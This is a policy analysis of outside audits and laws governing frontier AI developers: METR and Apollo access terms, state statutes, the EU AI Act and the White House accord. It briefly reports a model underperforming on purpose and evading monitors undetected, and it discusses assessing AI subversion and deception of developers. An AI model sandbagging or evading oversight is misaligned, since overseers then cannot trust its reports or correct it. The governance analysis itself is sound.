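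METR had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In October 2025, METR said it had read both the full report and the version redacted for publication. It asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR was critiquing Anthropic's case rather than gathering evidence to build its own.

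The difference matters most when a company's argument depends on evidence that readers cannot check. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used models and on internal monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, but it included only summaries of both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects and tried to indicate where the evidence had influenced the conclusions. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence. Readers could learn whether METR found the argument convincing, but little about how Anthropic's managers had used it.

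### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced the arrangement that gives six METR staff access close to that of an employee. It covers the company's safety practices and risk management as well as its models, so METR can examine governance directly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That should help METR learn about problems nobody has written down.

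METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public. METR has closer access than evaluators in the middle tier and similar publication rights.

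Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is discussing work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and other areas. NDTV also reports talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio and Faculty may learn something about how Anthropic manages risk, but neither has the job of finding out who can stop a release.

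On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, METR's access looks like AAL-2, perhaps higher in places. It falls short of AAL-3 because METR cannot see details of the model architecture and has no stated authority to examine every decision.

Excluding legally privileged material could matter more for governance. If managers ask lawyers whether releasing a model would breach the company's policy, METR may be unable to read the answer. The company has a legitimate reason to protect legal advice, but the exclusion would cover some of the frankest discussions of a possible breach.

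METR has published two assessments of Anthropic since the announcement, both listed in its *Updates*. The first, on 20 October, reviewed the section of the August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, reviewed the section on automated AI research. Like METR's earlier reviews, each covers one part of a report that Anthropic wrote. As of 5 November, METR's list did not yet include a separate assessment of how Anthropic makes decisions.

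### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it presented as part of meeting its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Its chief executive had gone further in September, when he promised to match Anthropic's pledge of embedded evaluators with employee-level access.

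Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is sending a team of six for four months. Its staff will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did plan it, people could detect the reasoning behind it.

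The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. OpenAI had already admitted that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

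Transluce, another research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also receive information on how test results influence release decisions. That follow-up is the only work planned under the four agreements that would directly examine how OpenAI decides whether to release a model.

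| Arrangement | What the assessors examine | How far this covers governance |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Directly, apart from the excluded material |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only the reasoning in that chapter |
| Faculty at Anthropic (under discussion) | Model tests and behaviour, among other areas | Little, on the announced plan |
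| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Subversion by models, and whether anyone would detect it | Tests whether a control works, but not who acts on a warning |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Not at all |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; perhaps monitoring later | Not in the first assessment; the second would test a company control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | Partly now; release decisions in 2027 if the follow-up goes ahead |

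The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is true of the first round, so OpenAI's agreements, though they may be useful, mostly provide more model evaluation by people with better access. An assessor could spend four months at OpenAI without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had approved the last release.

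### Who decides what readers see?

In the week Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks told the agency that a complication is that a company's intellectual property may also be relevant to the risks of its models. According to NDTV, another person said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

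The companies' worry is reasonable, because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a careless remark by one of its staff could reveal to one company what the other is building. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest keeps information from most of METR's own staff. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

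On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published conditions it wanted developers to accept. Under these conditions, evaluators would be able to interview staff in private, publish their assessments promptly, and tell readers about limits on their access and anything the company had removed.

Anthropic accepted much of this. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, and METR can publish without its approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR can then describe in general terms what was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

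Suppose METR concludes that Anthropic's monitors would miss a certain kind of deception because of an unusual feature of the model's design. Anthropic could make METR delete its description of the feature, but not the conclusion. METR could then say that the public version leaves out its main evidence, so readers would know they still had to rely on METR's judgement.

METR had accepted weaker terms at OpenAI a few months earlier. Between 21 July and 11 August, it and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any such removals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the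 summary therefore could not tell whether it was complete.

The November agreement with Apollo improves on this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects what readers can conclude. But OpenAI can also limit the findings by withholding information from the assessors on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and follow-up questions about confidential matters go through the company, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reports.

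Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a manager ignored a warning, the team cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it would seriously handicap a governance assessment, because people often learn from conversations, not records, that a procedure is being ignored.

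Transluce cannot publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of the article's objections against the terms OpenAI and the assessors have published.

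Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed have made similar complaints, saying the terms make it easy to hide problems. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that the chief executive had already promised in public. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, and the company may have been right about the breach. Even so, employees who meet Apollo's team will probably remember the dismissals.

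Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI don't require this. At OpenAI, Apollo can list the questions it could not answer, but readers have to decide for themselves how suspicious to be.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

An assessor with generous access and full publication rights may still be lenient with a company it wants to work with again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They also say letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

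Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers changed this system for some plants, picked at random, and left it in place for the others.

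At the plants with new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Inspectors then repeated some of the measurements. Later in the experiment, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even where the repeat measurements were higher. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules, and the plants reduced their pollution.

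The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work. But the researchers made all the changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than governance. An inspector can measure the gas from a chimney again, but two honest assessors might disagree about whether a risk committee really challenged the chief executive.

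The AI arrangements include only some of the Gujarat remedies. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own assessors, so assignment is neither random nor independent. Random assignment might not change much at first, because so few organisations are qualified, but a public body could at least select assessors from an approved list.

The comparison is more favourable on payment, at least for METR. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free usage. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore risk upsetting a company when a small consultancy might not be able to. It still needs companies to give it access, and a developer that disliked its findings could choose another assessor next time.

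In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving several companies, METR explained that it needs good working relationships with them. It had therefore offered participants a "silent exit option", which let them leave the exercise without publicity, and had challenged redactions only when they seemed especially important. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims. METR was under pressure to show this restraint even though the companies were not paying it.

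It would be a mistake to treat Goodfire's work for OpenAI as an independent audit, though it may be valuable to the company. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer.

Neither company has announced anything like Gujarat's repeat inspections. OpenAI has four assessors, but they study different questions, so they will rarely catch one another's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep records that would let someone else repeat their work. They also want an oversight body that can inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, assessors are not directly rewarded for being right, though they still have reputations to protect.

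Brundage and colleagues would also keep auditing separate from consulting. METR has advised developers on writing their safety frameworks and may now have to judge whether Anthropic's framework works, which would put it in a position similar to SaferAI's when it rated G42. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They concede that strict rules may be hard to apply while so many experts have worked for, or own shares in, the companies that need auditing.

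### Can six people cover one company?

Anthropic has given a team of independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading that comes with this access. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both can be right, since a small team is far better than none but still too small to vouch for everything.

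Past work shows that a few people can find problems when the question is narrow. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Finding them so quickly suggests that there were plenty to find, but it is weak evidence about the systems that person did not reach.

Assessors who check only a sample of a company's decisions are more likely to find a repeated failure than a single one, even if the single one is disastrous. Suppose a company makes 200 important risk decisions in a year, and assessors have time to examine 30 of them, chosen at random. If ten of the 200 broke the company's rules, the assessors have about an 81% chance of finding at least one. If only one did, the chance falls to 30 in 200, or 15%.

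METR's team can do better than chance at finding a bad decision by concentrating on major launches and following up on what employees say, but it can do worse than chance if someone at the company has kept that decision out of the records. AAL-2 audits have the same weakness.

AI can help assessors with the reading, but not yet dependably. When METR and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A larger team would help, and METR has the money to hire one, but other evaluators and the developers want to employ the same specialists.

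Six people could reasonably try to answer a few specific questions about governance in a year. They might trace the last three release decisions from the first test result to the final approval, or check what happened to every warning that staff raised about one model. They would need to cover much more to say that Anthropic as a whole manages its risks well.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell says the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. The examiners also have legal authority, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

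## What do laws and government agreements require, and who checks?

Frontier AI developers are now subject to laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. To check compliance, California and New York rely mainly on what companies and their employees report. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, and the European Commission can demand documents and examine models itself.

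### California turns promises into legal duties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its most demanding requirements apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of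 its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's own use of its models. One topic is internal governance, meaning the practices that ensure the company carries out the rest. SB 53 doesn't specify those practices. A company with no chief risk officer, internal audit team or board risk committee could comply by describing whatever it has instead.

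SB 53 now prohibits some lapses that outsiders could once only complain about. By the day it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If xAI released a model like Grok 4 today and published the model card weeks later, it would probably be breaking the law. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so readers get a record of changes but no advance notice. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it did not prevent the change, because a company may replace its framework as long as it explains why.

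SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The imaginary company that measured a hacking score of 68% and published 54% might be breaking this rule. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the 68% score, and SB 53 creates no inspectors to look for it.

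California mostly has to wait for developers to send it information. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records law, but from January 2027 the public will get a yearly summary of incidents with identifying details removed.

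The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than it sounds. Three of its four categories apply only if someone has been killed or injured, or a catastrophe has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. As far as is publicly known, the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and it happened during a test, though that test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

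Lawmakers deliberately narrowed some of these requirements. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and kept assessments of internal use out of public view. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Outside evaluators are not on the list of permitted recipients,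 so an Anthropic engineer who confided in the METR team could not rely on this part of the law for protection.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks and reports, and the state has since sued OpenAI. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. It is a far smaller share for the leading developers, although penalties for several violations could add up.

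### New York wants detail and sets up an office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, bill 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats SB 53's ten topics and most of its definitions almost word for word.

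New York's act requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's only asks them to describe their approach. Companies in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

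New York's law also creates an office to administer it. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. The office can write rules and ask for more information, for example after a serious incident. Companies must send their summaries of internal risk every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office is the closest thing to a dedicated supervisor in any of the three states, but the act doesn't expressly give it the right to enter a company and inspect its records.

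### Illinois requires an auditor

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes from California's SB 53, including the ten topics. The real addition is the audit. Both laws require, in nearly the same words, an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly credits Illinois with going further than California on these requirements.

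A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes.

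The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the part of the law on frameworks and publication, which includes following its own framework. The audit report must describe any material deviations and explain why they happened. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people responsible for compliance and given them enough power. Doing that part well requires more than comparing documents. The required audit does not cover the law's sections on incident reports and whistleblowing.

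Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state officials who decide whether to sue can also request the report, but oddly, the company may redact their copy too.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that the researchers in Gujarat replaced. Illinois has not adopted random assignment, central payment or repeat inspections. The ban on shared financial interests should exclude the worst conflicts, but it does not remove the auditor's wish to be hired again. The act also sets no minimum level of assurance. One auditor might spend months sampling logs while another spends a few weeks reading documents, and both could say they had followed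 accepted auditing standards. Readers could tell the difference only from the report's description of the auditor's method and the information reviewed.

### Europe can judge the framework itself

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

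The Code covers internal governance in more detail than the American laws do. Signatories must decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the process works. These roles resemble the three lines of defence, although the Code doesn't require an internal audit team. Signatories must also give the people in these roles adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. At least once a year, they must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether staff are following it.

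Signatories send their frameworks and reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see much less, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can request documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Companies will take that more seriously than a $1 million fine, but fines are effective only if the Commission has enough expert staff to find violations.

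### California prepares a market for auditors

Illinois requires audits but sets only general requirements for who can do them. A California law sets requirements for the expertise and methods of "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI models and systems. But the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the law on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

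California's Government Operations Agency has to certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois' audit requirement begins. CIO Dive reports that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws could help a company find a competent auditor, but SB 813 does not require it to look for one, and Illinois does not require its auditors to be certified by California.

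Certification could also address a conflict of interest that a rule about shareholdings would not cover. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI had no obvious way to influence the findings through the credits, but an investigator with less money than METR could become dependent on such help. A certifying agency could require auditors to disclose it or arrange for someone else to pay.

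### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
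3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The accord is more specific about internal structure than SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, none of which requires a board committee. On paper, it calls for such a committee, which several developers lacked when Stelling and colleagues rated their frameworks. It also covers models during training as well as after release.

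However, nobody can enforce the agreement. The president called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it includes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. The text says companies "should" adopt the four layers and that it "may make sense to codify" them later, as Bloomberg's Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Amazon and Microsoft, which have both published frameworks, are not among the six signatories.

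The accord also leaves the most important details of the audit undefined: who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how auditors should test the controls and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do if an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a release. A company could therefore appoint a friendly auditor, keep the report private and still announce that it had honoured the accord.

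The administration met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

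These dates make it easier to notice a company that has done nothing. By February, a journalist could reasonably ask each company for its auditor's name and the date of the board meeting. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and the companies appear to be setting those standards themselves. A board committee that meets in January will have little to review except plans, and if the auditor has only just started, the directors cannot yet know whether the controls work.

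It is also unclear what work will count as an audit, because the accord defines neither "auditor" nor "evaluator". OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of meeting the accord. Apollo Research's work on subversion is relevant to the third layer, while Goodfire's help with training is not an independent check, but OpenAI could count both as audits.

The accord might still have some legal effect through state law. If a company falsely claimed that an auditor had approved its controls, California's attorney general could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could still ignore the accord without penalty as long as it said nothing false.

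If Congress turned the accord into law, some state rules might no longer apply. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even without an override, all three states let a company follow an approved federal regime instead of at least some state requirements. In New York this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois it could apply to the whole act, but only if the federal regime also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. A weak federal reporting rule would therefore not release companies from the Illinois audits unless Congress explicitly overrode the state's act.

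| Instrument | What it asks of internal governance | Who verifies | What the public sees | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | A published framework that describes governance practices; an anonymous reporting channel | No routine outside check; the attorney general enforces | The framework, changes with reasons, and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
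| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same ten topics, described "in detail" | A new state office receives reports and writes rules; the attorney general enforces | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit from January 2028 | The same ten topics, and an anonymous reporting channel | A yearly auditor chosen and paid by the company; the attorney general enforces | The same documents, plus an audit summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
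| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Assigned responsibilities, adequate resources, a healthy risk culture and a yearly review of the framework | The European Commission | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing directly; they set standards for auditors | The state certifies verification organisations and keeps a registry of auditors | The registry | None for a developer that does not use the voluntary scheme |
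| White House accord, dates from December 2026 | Internal controls, a checking team and an independent board committee | An external auditor or evaluator, undefined | Undefined | None |

### Do these laws reward vague policies?

All three state laws punish a company for breaking its own framework. That gives a published promise some force. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove promises the company might break, as argued in the critique of the RAISE Act mentioned earlier.

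Suppose a company considers promising an outside test before every release. Its lawyers estimate a 10% chance each year that staff will miss a test and the attorney general will win a case over it. At California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If the company instead writes in its framework that it "may" arrange a test, the expected cost is close to zero.

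A large developer would not weaken its framework to save $100,000, though it might do so to avoid a lawsuit that makes its internal emails public. If the maximum fine were $100 million, the expected cost would rise to $10 million a year, giving the company a much stronger reason both to keep the promise and to avoid making it. Larger fines therefore help only if the law also sets a minimum for what companies must promise.

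There is little evidence yet that the fines have had this effect. xAI changed "will" to "may" in its framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed SB 53. After the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave competition as its reason. Companies had motives for vague wording before anyone could fine them for breaking a promise, so the law may only strengthen an existing habit.

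SB 53 sets a few minimum requirements for what a framework contains. A company can't leave out any of the ten topics, because failing to publish a compliant framework is a violation, and it can't set its own definition of catastrophe. A company that planned only for disasters with thousands of casualties, the scale described in OpenAI's 2025 framework, would miss many that the law covers. However, SB 53 doesn't say how low thresholds or how strong safeguards must be, so a company could mention every topic and promise very little about any of them.

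New York's requirement for a detailed description helps somewhat, because a court might find that a single sentence on governance falls short. But a company can describe a weak process in detail. Bill 10456, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May, would go further by ordering the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. These standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year. A company could then break the law by having too weak a framework, even if it followed that framework perfectly.

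The same senator, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a second bill that day, which addresses vagueness more directly. Bill 10373 in the New York State Senate (2026) would require an outside verifier to report each year on whether a company had followed its framework and where the text needed more "clarity and detail" to make compliance easier to assess. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary. From 2029 companies could use only verifiers accredited by the state, and officials could read the full report without redactions. A company could still write "may consider", but the verifier would be expected to point out that such wording makes it impossible to tell whether the company had complied.

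Illinois' audit deals with only part of the problem. A company with a vague framework could easily show that it had "substantially complied". But the auditor must also assess internal controls and the power of the people responsible for them, and vague wording protects the company less there. If the person in charge of safety can't delay a launch, the auditor should report that, even if the company never promised in its framework that they could.

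Of the laws now in force, the EU's come closest to solving the problem. The Code tells signatories to divide each systemic risk into tiers based on what a model can do. According to the text METR quotes, these tiers must be "measurable", so a company that wrote only that it would respond to "substantially" greater danger would have trouble complying. The same text requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, which stops a company from using a scale that ends where its current model already is. Companies can also be fined for failing to meet the duties in the Act, so a vague framework gives them less protection and may count against them. But each company still proposes its own tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the Commission has to know enough about frontier models to recognise when a company has set these too high.

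## Does good governance on paper go with safer conduct?

Lawmakers and auditors hope that a company with better oversight will also do less harm. Nobody can check this properly for AI companies yet, because there are few of them and no common record of their accidents. Researchers have checked it in older industries, where governments have collected figures on pollution and injuries for decades. Companies that adopted a management standard became safer than their peers in one case but not in another.

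### Chemical companies set their own targets

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

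The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste either by redesigning its production or by using less paper in the office. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association had not expelled any company for doing too little. AI safety frameworks work in much the same way when a developer chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them.

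*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the programme had cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. It used the reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their toxic chemical releases. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the other firms were the comparison group.

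King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. Since large plants release more than small ones, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally release each year. A plant's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this estimate. They averaged these figures across a firm's plants, giving more weight to the larger ones.

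In 1990, firms were more likely to belong to the programme if they already polluted more than expected for their size and branch of industry, if they were large, or if they had well-known names. King and Lenox suggest that such firms had the most to gain from the programme's good reputation, which could protect them after an accident or in a lawsuit.

Members also failed to catch up. From 1990 to 1996, their relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members', by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. For total emissions, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole nearly halved over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction without mentioning that non-members were improving faster.

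King and Lenox are cautious about blaming the programme. When they compared each firm's relative emissions with its own earlier record, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The data are therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

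By 2002 the industry had tightened the programme, replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studies OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like Responsible Care, the standard requires companies to have certain processes but not to achieve a set result. The main difference is that an outside firm must certify the company.

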